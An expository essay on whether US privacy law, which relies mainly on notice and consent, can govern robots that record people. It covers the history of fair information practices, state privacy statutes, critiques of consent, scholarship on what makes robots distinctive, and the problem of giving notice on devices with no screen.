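# Whether existing US privacy law can govern robots

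## US privacy law and its reliance on notice and consent

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses, and acts physically on the world. Robot vacuum cleaners, sidewalk delivery robots, and household assistants must all gather information about the places they move through, and many send some of it to the company that built or operates them. No single US statute governs what that company may do with this information. The rules come from federal consumer protection law, industry-specific statutes, a growing number of state laws, private lawsuits, and the Constitution. Most of them rely on notice and consent (also called notice and choice), which allows a business to collect personal data if it tells people what it is doing and they agree or do not object.

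### How a broad code became notice and consent

In 1972 the federal Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) appointed a committee to study computerised records about people. The committee's report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), contained a Code of Fair Information Practices, which the advocacy group EPIC, in *The Code of Fair Information Practices*, describes as the committee's central contribution. The code had five principles. No system of personal records should exist in secret. People should have a way to find out what a record holds about them and how an organisation uses it. They should have a way to stop information gathered for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. They should also have a way to correct mistakes. Any organisation that keeps such records should make sure they are reliable and guard them against misuse. Consent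 appears only in the third principle, where it applies to new uses of information already gathered. Control Data, a large computer maker of the time, endorsed all five principles in a statement that *Creative Computing* (1976) reprinted.

In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, expanded the code into eight principles. Its nonbinding guidelines call for limits on collection, accurate data, purposes stated by the time of collection, limits on other uses, security, openness, individuals' rights to see and challenge their records, and someone accountable for following these principles. Consent again plays a small part, because the guidelines call for the person's knowledge or consent "where appropriate" and limit collection in any case. This family of principles is known as the Fair Information Practices, and Gellman (2025)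 traces many national privacy laws back to it.

The list of principles then got shorter in the United States. Cate (2006), in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, distinguishes substantive principles, such as limits on use, which restrain a company whatever the individual says, from procedural ones, such as consent and access, which give the individual a say. Cate criticizes lawmakers in the 1990s and 2000s, in Europe as well as America, for keeping mostly the procedural principles. The record of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, supports this criticism. Its report *Privacy Online* (FTC, 1998) lists notice, choice, access, security and enforcement as the core principles of privacy protection, but omits the OECD's limit on collection. A company could follow the FTC's principles while collecting as much data as it liked, provided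 it disclosed that it was doing so.

Solove (2024) recounts in *Murky Consent* that websites began to post privacy notices voluntarily in the late 1990s, and that the FTC gave the notices some force by treating a broken promise in one as a deceptive trade practice. The FTC told Congress in 1998 that a website could give notice by posting a page and that a user could exercise choice by clicking a box, and it asked for legislation only to protect children. By 2000 it had concluded that self-regulation was not enough and asked for a broader statute. Congress had meanwhile applied notice and choice to one industry through the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which requires banks to send customers a privacy notice and let them opt out of some sharing.

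In the United States, a company may generally collect personal data unless a particular rule forbids it, and consent matters where such a rule exists. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead requires a company to have one of six lawful bases, such as consent, before it processes anyone's personal data.

### The law now in force

Seven bodies of law bear on a robot that records people. They differ in whom they bind and in how much a person's consent matters.

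| Body of law | Whom it binds | What consent does |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices | Most businesses; banks, airlines and most non-profits fall outside | A clear, truthful disclosure usually answers a charge of deception, but not always a charge of unfairness |
| Federal sector statutes (health, finance, children's online data and others) | Only the kinds of business each statute names | Usually lifts the restriction, by opt-in or by failure to opt out |
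| State consumer privacy statutes | Mostly businesses above a certain size | Silence permits most uses; sensitive data usually needs opt-in; a few bans hold regardless |
| Biometric statutes, above all the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Private organisations that collect face geometry, voiceprints or fingerprints | In Illinois, a written release permits collection but not sale |
| Federal and state wiretap statutes | Almost everyone, private individuals included | Federal law accepts the consent of one party to a conversation; some states require everyone's |
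| Privacy torts: rights to sue, mostly made by courts, over wrongs such as intrusion into private affairs | Everyone | Defeats the claim |
| The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches | Government only | Removes the need for a warrant |

The sector statutes leave large gaps. Federal health privacy law covers a robot that a hospital uses, but generally not the same robot when its maker sells it to a family. The statutes also have different standards for consent. In Solove's survey, the children's privacy statute requires a parent's express permission, the bank statute treats a customer's silence as agreement, and the video rental statute uses both methods for different disclosures.

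State legislatures have done the most to fill the gaps. Twenty-three states have enacted comprehensive consumer privacy laws, four of them in 2026, according to a press release from a technology trade association (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*). The law firm Smith Anderson counts nineteen in effect (*Data Privacy in 2026*). The four new laws take effect on 1 January 2027 in Louisiana and Oklahoma, 1 May 2027 in Alabama and 1 January 2028 in Vermont (Venable, 2026, *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update*). Including Florida's narrower statute adds one to each total, and published counts usually disagree because some include it and others don't (IAPP, *Retrospective 2024 in comprehensive state data privacy law*). In Massachusetts, both chambers have passed bills, but the ACLU of Massachusetts is still campaigning over the final text (*Lawmakers should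 finish what they started*).

US state consumer privacy laws are more alike than the common term "patchwork" suggests. Nearly all take a notice-and-choice approach, according to *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026). A business must publish what data it collects and why, and people may opt out of some uses, typically the sale of their data, targeted advertising and certain kinds of automated profiling. Most of the laws require opt-in consent for data they class as sensitive. Most also leave enforcement to the state attorney general and give individuals no right to sue. The usual fine is $5,000 to $10,000, according to Solove.

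A few provisions have begun to depart from the notice-and-consent model. Maryland imposes a strict duty of data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more personal data than a stated purpose needs. Virginia and Connecticut now forbid businesses to sell precise location data, and New Jersey forbids anyone to sell sensitive data. Venable sees a trend towards bans that apply regardless of consent. So far, these bans mostly concern what happens to information after a company has it.

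Congress has passed no general privacy law. Bills in 2022 and 2024 failed, largely over whether a federal standard should override stronger state ones, and a third, the SECURE Data Act, has stalled since its introduction in April 2026. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quotes an expert who called the chance of passage before the end of the year "vanishingly small". Even that bill would still rely on notice, because it limits data collection to what is reasonably necessary for a purpose that the company chooses and discloses. *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (Roll Call, 2026) reports the objection of EPIC's Caitriona Fitzgerald that businesses could do as they pleased so long as they disclosed it in a policy few consumers read. At the same hearing, Republican member Cliff Bentz admitted that he often scrolls past such policies and clicks "yes".

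Consent also plays a less visible role in court-made rules. Kaminski (2015), in *Robots in the Home*, notes that American judges often treat a person who reveals something as having accepted the risk that it will spread. A couple who embraced at a fair could not complain when the press published a photograph of them. The same idea underlies the Fourth Amendment's third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a third party, such as the numbers they dial through a telephone company. No one in these cases had signed an agreement, and the courts instead inferred acceptance from conduct, which is much easier to establish.

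### Solove's case against consent

US privacy law relies heavily on consent, but Solove has argued for more than a decade that people mostly do not really give it. He considers consent meaningful when it is informed, free of coercion and undue manipulation, and given by someone able to weigh the risks. He thinks these conditions are almost never met when people hand over personal data.

The simplest problem with notice and consent is that people rarely read the terms. Solove cites research in which only one or two of every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and another study in which making people click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by 1%. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 gives bank customers a right to stop some sharing of their data, but a survey found that only 0.5% had used it. American rules treat the other 99.5% as having consented,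 though they probably just ignored the notice.

Reading privacy notices more diligently would not help people much. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor calculated in 2008 that reading every notice a person encounters would take over 200 hours a year. Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested notices of varying simplicity and found that simplifying them had essentially no effect on what people understood or were willing to disclose. Short notices also leave out detail that a careful reader would want. Solove adds that the risk often comes from what a company will later infer by combining one person's data with other people's, which no notice can describe well in advance. Solove, who has studied privacy for over twenty-five years, says he does not know enough to decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

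Buyers can only accept or reject a company's terms as a whole. In a study of 122 leading websites, every one reserved the right to change its terms unilaterally, so a person who agrees today also agrees to any later changes. Leaving can mean doing without services that everyone else uses. Offering more detailed choices would give people too many decisions to make, since thousands of organisations hold data about any one person and each might ask several questions. Solove therefore thinks that European opt-in consent, though better, also fails.

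Most of this evidence concerns websites, banks and software, and some of it is old, but notice and consent seems unlikely to work better for connected devices. Solove notes that they often have no screen to show the terms, and that a single purchase can involve separate terms of use, a privacy policy, a warranty and a software licence.

Solove reports a counterargument from the contract scholar Brian Bix that most modern contracts lack real consent, but courts sensibly enforce them anyway because commerce needs predictable agreements. A notice that no customer reads can also be useful, since the FTC can read it and hold the company to it. However, this second argument supports notice but not consent, and the FTC has little to enforce when a company's notice promises little.

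Solove would keep consent, because rules that decide for people what they may share take away their choice even more directly, a problem he had already described in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). His later proposal treats most privacy consent as "murky", too doubtful to give a company more than a weak and limited licence to use data. The company would owe four duties whatever the person had clicked. It would have to obtain consent without trickery, avoid uses that would surprise people, put their interests ahead of its own, and not expose them to unreasonable risk.

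### The argument that robots need new law

Solove's critique applies to a weather app as much as to a robot. Anyone who thinks robots present a special difficulty for American privacy law has to show something more, and the argument for that view goes as follows:

1. US law permits most collection of personal data on the strength of notice and consent.
2. Notice and consent justify collection only if the person affected learns of it, understands it and can refuse, and only if the collection stays within what the company described.
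3. Robots often defeat these conditions.
4. Other US rules do not fill the gap.
5. So the law needs reform.

*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), by Solove himself and Woodrow Hartzog, is the best-known challenge to the opening claim that US privacy law relies on notice and consent for most data collection. Solove and Hartzog examined the FTC's enforcement record and found a "common law" of privacy, made up of settled, fairly specific rules, some of which apply whatever a company's privacy policy says. In testimony to Congress in 2010, the FTC also distinguished its promotion of notice, choice, access and security from its action against specific harms. The agency therefore does more than police broken promises. This does not overturn the claim about most collection, which Solove's 2026 description of the state statutes supports. The exceptions matter more to whether other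 rules fill the gap left by notice and consent.

The second step is a moral claim that American courts do not apply. They enforce unread contracts and infer acceptance of risk from behaviour, and Bix would say they are right to, at least for contracts. If meaningful consent is as rare as Solove believes, the second step condemns nearly all commercial data collection, not robots in particular. It is more useful for comparing degrees of consent than as a pass-or-fail test. Someone who skipped the terms on a website at least had an opportunity to read them, while a bystander, meaning anyone a robot senses who neither bought it nor accepted its terms, may have had none.

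Erin Relford, a privacy engineer at Google writing for IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, argues that existing safeguards assumed a user who starts the interaction by opening an app or typing an address. An autonomous robot can start the encounter itself, with a person who may not know which company owns it or whether a human is operating it remotely. Relford recommends signs at entrances, lights that show when a camera is on, and collecting less data, all of which a company could do without any new law. Kaminski raises a related concern that the law has not settled whether an owner who allows a robot into a room has also allowed it to record there. Kaminski notes, however, that a court could hold that an owner who knows a robot can wander anywhere has accepted the loss of privacy, in which case consent would still work, at least for the owner.

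The fourth step, that nothing else fills the gap, is the most disputed. Solove and Hartzog think the FTC's decisions could grow into a full regulatory regime built on what consumers expect. Kaminski points out that when a person shares information with a company, the third-party doctrine weakens that person's protection against the police, but the law governing private parties obliges the company to protect the information. So other rules exist, though it is less clear how far they reach. Reidenberg and colleagues (2015) help answer that question by sorting privacy wrongs into those a company could avoid by putting the right statement in its notice and those no notice could cure. If the wrongs robots cause are mostly of the first kind, better notices under existing law might be enough.

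People who accept all this may still disagree about reform. Proia, Simshaw and Hauser (2015), in *Consumer Cloud Robotics and the Fair Information Practice Principles*, use the existing principles as their framework, ask how home robots that rely on remote servers could comply, and want engineers and privacy lawyers to start talking early. Kaminski expects household robots to lead courts to revise their own doctrines, which would be reform without a statute. The trade association behind the 2026 count of state laws wants one national standard and warns that differing requirements raise costs, while EPIC and most Democrats at the June hearing feared that a national standard would override stronger state rules. The conclusion also depends on a premise not stated in the five steps, that the harm from leaving the gap open is greater than the cost of closing it. That premise is easier to support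 for a vacuum cleaner that transmits pictures of people than for one that only maps furniture.

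## What distinguishes a robot from other recording devices

A robot vacuum has to track its position, or it will clean some parts of the floor twice and miss others. It can do this by measuring the distance to the walls with a laser or by filming the room, but only filming produces pictures of people. Two robots that do the same job can therefore reveal very different things about a household.

### What robots sense and where the data goes

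Most robot vacuums have simple sensors for bumps and stairs. Many also have lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and some have a camera that recognises cables and other obstacles. The vacuum uses these readings to build a map of the size and layout of the rooms. Robots for companionship or home monitoring sense more. In *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) searched Amazon in February 2024 for general-purpose social robots for the home and selected five, including Amazon's Astro. Together, they offered visual recognition, voice recognition, expressive communication, personalisation, navigation and mapping, and an internet connection.

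Sidewalk delivery robots generally carry cameras on several sides so they can avoid pedestrians and cross roads, and they often have radar or ultrasonic sensors too. Security robots are used specifically to watch people. Some have thermal cameras, and *Robots in the Age of Digital Surveillance*, an article by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, describes a patrol robot that logs the presence of people's phones in a park.

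A robot has to keep sensing as it navigates because it cannot rely on its movements going to plan. Wheels slip, people move chairs, and someone may have shut a door since the last trip. *Schrödinger's Robot* (Kerr, 2019) describes how the software of Xavier, a robot that Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1990s, gave a probability to each place and direction the robot might be in, and adjusted these probabilities as the robot moved and its sensors took new readings. Suppose such a robot's software gives a 30% chance to being beside a doorway and a 70% chance to being beside a blank wall. A sensor then reports an opening, which it does 90% of the time at a doorway and 10% of the time, by mistake, at a wall. The chance of a doorway rises to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%.

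After this calculation, the robot no longer needs the sensor reading. Navigation requires a robot to sense its surroundings all the time, but it does not require the robot or its maker to keep the recordings. A map has to last longer than a single reading. Engineers may also want old recordings to improve their software, but that purpose is separate from navigation.

Some processing has to happen on the robot, since a machine about to run into a toddler cannot wait for a server to reply. Other data often leaves the home. Floor maps commonly go to the company's servers so that the owner can see them in an app. Video leaves the home when the owner checks on the house from work, or when a remote operator controls the robot and sees through its sensors. Voice assistants typically listen for a wake word on the device and send what follows to the cloud. The law professor Ryan Calo (2015) notes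 in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* that some robots run even their core functions over the internet. A software update can also move a function from the robot to a server without changing anything the owner can see.

### Which features matter for privacy

Calo's *Robots and Privacy* (2012) divides the effects of robots on privacy into direct surveillance, increased access and social meaning. Direct surveillance is the most familiar, because robots make it cheaper to watch people and can go where a human observer cannot. In a talk the same year, *Robots, Privacy & Society*, Calo called surveillance the principal use of robots after industrial manufacturing. That description fits drones better than the robot vacuum cleaners many people now own.

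Increased access means that a robot lets outsiders see into places they previously could not. Once the owner brings in a machine with sensors and connects it to the internet, other people may use the connection. A post on the Lifeboat Foundation's website cites research that found attackers could remotely hack several home robots then on sale and get video and sound from inside the home. The post adds that governments could use legal process to gain access to the same robots.

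Social meaning is Calo's most original category. People respond to robots somewhat as they respond to living beings, so a robot may affect them even if it records nothing. In the 2010 essay *Peeping HALs*, Calo argues that privacy protects solitude, a temporary rest from other people in which someone can think and be curious without interference. A humanoid in the room signals that one is not alone. The essay recounts the social scientist Sherry Turkle's visit to Cog, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that turned its head to follow the largest moving object. Turkle knew this but was still happy when Cog "noticed" her, and she began competing with another visitor for its attention.

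Calo's 2015 article has a wider subject, which is what sets robots apart for the law in general. It names three essential qualities:

- Embodiment means that a robot has a physical presence and can act on the world, so that a software error can injure someone.
- Emergence means behaviour that is useful but that nobody specifically programmed or predicted. Calo avoids the more common word "autonomy" because it suggests that the machine has intentions.
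- Social valence is people's tendency to respond to a robot as if it were a living being.

Calo bases his account of robots' social valence partly on experiments by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues. Their subjects did not usually think humanlike robots were alive, but still attributed mental states to them and found it hard to cause them discomfort. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whom Calo cites as a critic, thinks researchers have overrated the tendency to treat computers as social beings. Even if Shneiderman is right about computers in general, a machine that moves around the room and turns towards people probably gives them more reason to react socially than a laptop does.

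Kaminski doubts that one list of robots' qualities can serve every area of law. A lawyer in an injury case may care most that a robot can break someone's leg, which has little to do with privacy. For privacy law, Kaminski picks out four features of household robots. They need to sense a great deal, and they often share the data with third parties. They move by themselves and can interfere with their surroundings, for instance by opening doors. They have social valence, meaning that people tend to respond to them as if they were social beings. They also process information in complex, unpredictable ways, so they may do things their owners never thought they had agreed to.

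Kaminski leaves embodiment off this list because she thinks it matters to privacy law only when it lets a robot move or gives it a social presence. This seems right. A heavy box with a camera inside also has a body, but if it stays still and looks like a box, it raises no privacy question that a smaller camera would not. Kaminski also puts sensing and sharing first, whereas Calo leaves them out of his essential qualities. Those qualities describe what is new about robots, and sensing is not new, but a court deciding a privacy case would have to start with what the robot recorded and who received it.

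Kaminski connects these features to two kinds of harm. One is harm to boundary management, which is how people control who can see, hear or reach them at a given moment. People shut doors, lower their voices, move further away, and confide in friends they trust not to repeat things. They also count on others forgetting. A robot may undermine these protections by coming through the door, sensing what humans cannot, or seeming trustworthy when it is not. The harm happens when the robot captures the information, because the person has misjudged who could observe them.

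The other harm is a violation of what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, which requires information to flow by the norms of the setting in which it was revealed. Whether a flow follows those norms depends on who collected the information, who received it, what it concerned and how the parties were related. A man who tells his wife about a pain in his chest might expect her to tell a doctor, but not an insurance company. If a robot in the kitchen records the conversation and its maker sells the recording to an insurer, the information has left its setting, even if the couple managed their boundaries well with everyone else in the house. Kaminski thinks either harm could lead people to behave more cautiously even at home.

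### One camera mounted in three places

Imagine the same camera, from the same company and under the same terms, on a shelf, on a robot vacuum and on a humanoid.

| | Shelf | Robot vacuum | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the camera sees | A fixed part of one room | Any room the vacuum can reach, from near the floor | Any room the robot can enter, from about head height, and the inside of anything it opens |
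| Who or what decides where it points | The person who placed it | Software, within limits the owner sets | Software or a remote operator |
| How someone can avoid it | Step out of view | Shut a door, or ask the owner to mark the room as off limits | Leave or ask it to go, since it may be able to open doors |
| What remains without the camera | Nothing | A floor map, if the vacuum has lidar | A sense that someone is there |

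Under contextual integrity, a robot hardly differs from other recording devices. If a company sells pictures of a family at breakfast, it breaks the same norms whether the camera was on a shelf or in a robot's head. The amount and variety of information would differ, but the same rule could govern what the company may do with the pictures.

Boundary management differs much more. People who live with a camera on a shelf learn where it points and can plan around it. This is harder with a vacuum, which may start on a schedule and enter the bedroom because someone left the door ajar. Emergence adds to the problem because a robot that plans its own route may go somewhere its owner did not foresee. Some features of vacuums make boundaries easier to manage, however. They are noisy, they cannot open doors, and owners can often mark areas on the map for them to avoid. A guest or other bystander can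 hear the vacuum coming but usually cannot change the map.

The humanoid can go further and see more, but it is also the hardest of the three to overlook, even for a guest who would never notice a small lens on a bookshelf. Calo observes that robots restore the cues of observation that people lose online, where nothing reminds them that a company is watching. These cues help only if the robot's appearance accurately shows what it senses, and a robot with decorative "eyes" could mislead people about where its cameras are.

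Removing the camera from each device separates the effects of recording from those of the device's presence. Without a camera, the shelf raises no privacy issue, and the vacuum's map reveals something about the home but little about what anyone did there. The humanoid could still make its owner feel watched while getting dressed. American privacy law has trouble addressing that feeling because, as Calo argues, it concentrates on flows of information, measurable harm, and notice and consent. A privacy notice, for example, has nothing to disclose if nobody collected any information.

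### Recordings that no person ever sees

The camera may also steer the robot or recognise a face without any human looking at the pictures. Several American authorities hold that nobody loses privacy in such cases. Richard Posner, then a federal judge, wrote that computer searches do not invade privacy because search programs "are not sentient beings". Bruce Boyden, writing about wiretap law, argues that intercepting a message requires at least the potential for a human to become aware of its contents. Matthew Tokson reaches a similar conclusion about information that only automated systems receive. Their view fits some ordinary experience, since few people feel exposed by a spam filter that processes all their email.

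Kerr, who held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa, disagrees. He treats privacy as a relation between a person, a fact about that person, and an observer who might learn it. The philosopher David Matheson's definition says that a person has privacy about a fact in relation to an observer if and only if the observer does not know that fact. Martijn Blaauw, another philosopher, adds that privacy comes in degrees and that an observer can reduce it without full knowledge, for example by forming a true and justified belief. This account does not require the observer to be human or conscious.

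Kerr then has to show that a machine can form beliefs of the right kind. He draws on Alvin Goldman's theory that what matters is whether a reliable process produced the belief. Thermometers are a problem for this theory because they report temperatures reliably but surely know nothing. Wilfrid Sellars therefore required an observer to recognise that its own reports are reliable, a test that small children and puppies would also fail. Kerr prefers Robert Brandom's weaker condition that the observer must in some sense grasp what would support the belief. He thinks robots such as Xavier meet it because they weigh evidence and revise their estimates.

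Target is a better example than Xavier, whose estimates concerned its own position in a corridor and revealed nothing personal about anyone. Kerr describes how the retailer used an algorithm to infer from women's shopping which of them were pregnant. A home robot does something comparable only if its software identifies people or draws conclusions about them. Kerr accepts a similar limit. He considered Amazon's Alexa and the talking doll Hello Barbie, as they were in 2019, incapable of forming beliefs, so he thought they reduced privacy only by passing information on to a more sophisticated observer.

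On this reasoning, a vacuum that uses distances to steer and then discards them takes no one's privacy. A visitor does lose privacy when a security robot matches their face to a list and keeps a door locked, even if no guard looks at the picture. Kerr distinguishes losing privacy from having it violated, and claims to have proved only that machines can cause the loss. He worries most about machines that act on their conclusions without human oversight, which is why the locked door is more troubling than the match alone. His opponents could reply that the visitor's real complaint is unfair treatment, but the robot had to identify the visitor before it could treat them that way, and a rule that counts only human viewing as a loss of privacy would not cover that step.

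Kerr and Calo disagree about objects that learn nothing, such as the Elf on the Shelf, a doll that parents tell their children is watching how they behave. Kerr thinks the doll does not reduce a child's privacy, though the child may feel watched. Calo's argument about solitude implies that this feeling matters by itself. Together, they identify two problems that a law about human access to data would miss: machines that learn things no person sees, and machines that change how people behave without learning anything.

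### Whether robots differ from phones and smart speakers

A sceptic could argue that robots need no special attention from privacy lawyers. Most adults already carry a camera, microphone and location tracker into the bedroom and bathroom, and millions of homes have a speaker that talks. A phone goes to more places than any robot vacuum and holds far more information about its owner. Open Rights Group's *Cautiously apocalyptic* quotes Julie Martin, a participant in a 2013 discussion of robotics, as saying, "It shouldn't be different because it's robotics." Martin thought that people had become too casual about data collection in general and hoped that robots would make them notice it.

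Kaminski grants part of this, placing household robots on the same spectrum as other internet-connected devices and claiming only that some of their features raise fairly unusual questions. Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar, objects to Calo's approach more fundamentally. In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), he rejects the search for a technology's essential characteristics apart from how people use it. He agrees that people treat robots partly as persons or animals, but expects them to do so inconsistently and often when it suits them. Someone might talk to a robot as a companion in the evening and undress in front of it the next morning as if it were a lamp. If people are this inconsistent, social valence is a poor basis for a general rule, though it could still matter in a particular case.

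The interviews by Bell and colleagues give the sceptic some support. In March and April 2024 they interviewed 19 American adults, 12 women and 7 men with an average age of 46, all of whom had used both smart home devices and AI chatbots. They showed participants a description of a robot combining the features of the five robots on Amazon and, with ethical approval, told them that a company was really developing it. They did not mention privacy or security until the last part of the interview, so participants raised any earlier concerns unprompted.

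About half of the participants worried about the robot's collection of sound and video. Only a few worried about navigation and mapping, even though these were on the list of features in front of them. Most explained what a social robot was by comparing it to something they already knew, often Alexa or ChatGPT. Who would use the robot mattered to them a good deal. Most had little or no privacy concern about buying one for themselves, while most had at least one privacy or security concern about giving one to a child. ("Most" in this study means 55% to 75%, or between 11 and 14 people.)

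A few participants did think movement made other risks worse. One imagined the robot going through her purse and looking at her credit cards, which a smart speaker could not do. This is close to Kaminski's view of movement, and it suggests that people may take mobility seriously once they picture something specific a robot could do with it. The participants were judging a description, and about half had never heard the term "social robot". One said she would not know where to begin having concerns until she had experienced it. The study therefore shows which worries people have before they own a robot, but it cannot show whether living with one for a month would change them. With 19 participants, mostly well educated, it also cannot estimate how common any worry is among Americans.

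Bell and colleagues also review other research with similar findings. A study of YouTube and Bilibili reviews of social home robots found privacy concerns in 7% of the comments. In a survey of US adults, 80% of them parents, respondents thought a robot would be useful in shared areas such as the living room but worried more about guests and children, who might not understand the risks. None of these studies compared people's reactions to the same camera on a stationary device and on a moving one, which would most directly test whether movement matters to them.

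A robot's movement may be harmful even if people don't worry about it. A phone goes where its owner takes it, and a speaker stays where its owner put it. Calo (2015), in *Robot-Sized Gaps in Surveillance Law*, says that robots differ from laptops because they "proactively explore the physical world", which makes them harder to plan around. Sceptics who see no difference between robots and other devices are right about much of what happens after a recording is made. A state that wants to stop companies selling recordings from inside the home has no good reason to cover robots and leave out speakers. But a rule about which rooms a device may enter on its own would make no sense for a speaker.

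Martin hopes that robots will prompt a wider debate about privacy, as Calo had predicted drones would. At the 2013 discussion, however, Kerr called himself "cautiously apocalyptic" about that prospect. Several states later limited surveillance by drones, but Calo complained in 2015 that lawmakers had left gaps by failing to think about robotics more broadly. A statute that covers only aircraft does not apply to a robot on the sidewalk or in the living room. Some of the people Bell and colleagues interviewed had stopped expecting much. One found it "terrifying" how much technology companies knew about her, but thought this was part of the "social contract" with them.

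## How a robot can tell people what it records

Notice and consent requires that people know about a recording before it happens. A website can post its terms on the page where it collects data, but a robot vacuum has no such page. It may also start work while the person who accepted its terms is out and someone else is at home.

### What counts as adequate notice

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define a notice at collection as one that a business gives a consumer at or before the point where it collects that person's information. The notice must state what information the business will collect and why, and whether it sells or shares the information, according to the rule reproduced in Prighter's *Notice at Collection of Personal Information*. The business must put the notice where people will come across it in time to decide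 not to deal with the business, or to tell it not to sell their information.

The maker of a robot vacuum can probably satisfy this rule for the buyer by showing the notice in an app during set-up, before the first run. Other people in the home are harder to reach. California law treats any state resident as a consumer, whether or not they bought anything, but a guest never sees the set-up screens.

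Californians can limit what a business does with their sensitive information. Under the 2026 rules, the business generally has to notify them of this right in the same manner as it collects the information, according to Inside Privacy's *California Finalizes Updates to Existing CCPA Regulations*. The rules give examples for connected devices such as smart televisions. A television can presumably show a message on its screen, but it is less clear what "the same manner" means for a robot that collects information by driving from room to room with a camera on. A spoken announcement might qualify, but a link on the company's website probably would not. The question will come up in family homes, because the rules now treat any information about a person the business actually knows is under 16 as sensitive.

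A notice can also go out of date, for example when a software update gives a robot's existing camera a new function. The 2020 text of California's statute, reprinted in Spirion (2020), barred a business from collecting new categories of information, or using information for new purposes, without a new notice, though the wording has since changed.

### Devices with no screen

The law professor Scott Peppet (2015) argues in *Regulating the Internet of Things* that connected devices are badly suited to notice and consent. Many are small and have no screen to display terms and no keyboard or touch screen to enter a choice. Website visitors can at least read the terms on the site while using it, but the buyer of a fitness tracker has to look for them in the box, in an app or on the maker's website.

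Peppet checked whether twenty popular devices, including fitness trackers, a thermostat and a breath-alcohol tester, came with privacy information. He bought many of them and obtained the printed guides for others. None had any privacy information in the box, or even mentioned that a privacy policy existed. Someone could buy one in a shop without knowing that it came with terms about data.

The policies were also hard to find online. iHealth made blood pressure monitors and scales, but the privacy policy on its website covered only the website. Its app showed users a licence agreement that referred to a separate privacy policy for the products without giving its location. The app's only other mention of privacy was under a tab labelled "Copyright", which referred to the same missing policy.

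Only three of the twenty products had policies that clearly stated which sensors the device contained or what data they collected. None explained how much of the data the device processed itself and how much it sent to the company. Many left it unclear whether sensor readings counted as "personal information", and companies usually gave themselves more freedom to share data that did not.

Peppet's sample was small, contained no robots and is now more than ten years old. Most of the faults he found were also avoidable, since a company can put a printed notice in the box. A 2017 draft of a California bill, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have required sellers to give buyers a short, plain notice at the point of sale of what a connected device collects. The law California eventually enacted dealt with security instead. Peppet wanted regulators to explain how notice should work on connected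 devices, and California's new examples partly do so.

Kaminski extends Peppet's argument to robots. She thinks notice and consent may suit robots particularly badly for two reasons. Robots may lack a way for people to enter privacy choices, and their makers may design them to calm people into accepting what the robots do. The first reason is weaker now that many home robots come with an app and some have screens and can talk, which gives them more ways to communicate than a thermostat has. The second reason is more specific to robots, because a friendly manner may discourage people from asking the questions a notice is supposed to answer.

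Robot makers' own privacy terms have many of the faults that Peppet found. Researchers looked for the terms of fifteen consumer robot companies and found that five had published none and two had policies covering only their websites. They scored the other eight companies' terms, including those of iRobot, Dyson and Ecovacs, from 0 to 3 on each of the OECD's eight privacy principles, based on how explicitly the text supported the principle. Two researchers scored every policy independently and then agreed on the results.

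Dyson scored highest, with 14 points out of 24, and Ecovacs lowest, with 6. The weakest area was limits on collection, where six companies scored 0 and two scored 1. Most asked users to accept everything at once instead of agreeing to each feature as they began using it. Some listed exactly what they collected, while others gave a few examples followed by "etc." or promised to keep data "for as long as is necessary". None identified the third parties that received the data. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company could score well on several principles by describing intrusive practices in detail. Two of the eight companies had been sold or gone into administration by the time of the study, so the results are better evidence of common drafting habits than of any company's terms today.

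### Tasks that nobody has planned in advance

Better drafting may not be enough if the company does not know what its robot will record. Proia and colleagues compare a factory robot, whose programmers try to specify every situation it will meet, with a home robot, which has to cope with whatever it finds. In their example, a robot fetching a bottle of water must find the right bottle and then the person who asked for it. On the way it may meet a closed door or a child on the floor. Nobody can list in advance everything the robot will need to sense, whereas the maker of the Nest thermostat could list the data it collected.

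How a robot's data will be used is also uncertain. Proia and colleagues discuss RoboEarth, a project that let robots share what they had learned through an online database. Data from the first time a robot grasps a cup might later help it, or another household's robot, serve a drink. The owner might think the robot collected the data for one errand, while the company regards the data as a permanent addition to what its robots can do.

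A company can respond by writing its notice broadly, but Proia and colleagues cite a federal review of in-car navigation services that criticised companies for giving broadly worded reasons for collecting location data. A robot maker that tries to list everything will leave things out, but a phrase like "to provide and improve our services" will tell people almost nothing.

This dilemma is limited because California law requires notice of the categories of information collected and the purposes for collecting it, not a list of every object the robot will see. The maker may not know that the robot will pass a medicine bottle on its way to the kitchen, but it knows that the robot has a camera, which rooms the robot can enter, and whether the pictures leave the house. It can disclose all of that before the first sale. It cannot disclose a purpose it has not thought of yet, so it should send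 a new notice when one arises.

The FTC has recommended that a phone app ask for permission on the screen just before it uses sensitive information, but a robot's owner may be at work when the robot comes across something sensitive. Proia and colleagues suggest using a website, and mention a motoring group's proposal that connected cars contact their owners by email or text message. A message could reach an owner who is away, but it would not inform a visitor near the robot. Frequent messages would also give owners more decisions than they have time for, which is one of Solove's objections to consent in general.

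### Notice through design

Calo's *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012) argues against giving up on notice. As Proia and colleagues report, he objects that neither its critics nor its defenders have identified and tested all the ways of giving it. This is a fair answer to much of the evidence against notice. The experiments that Solove cites, for example, compared longer and shorter texts. They show that rewriting a text achieves little, but they didn't test whether people would ignore a sound or a light.

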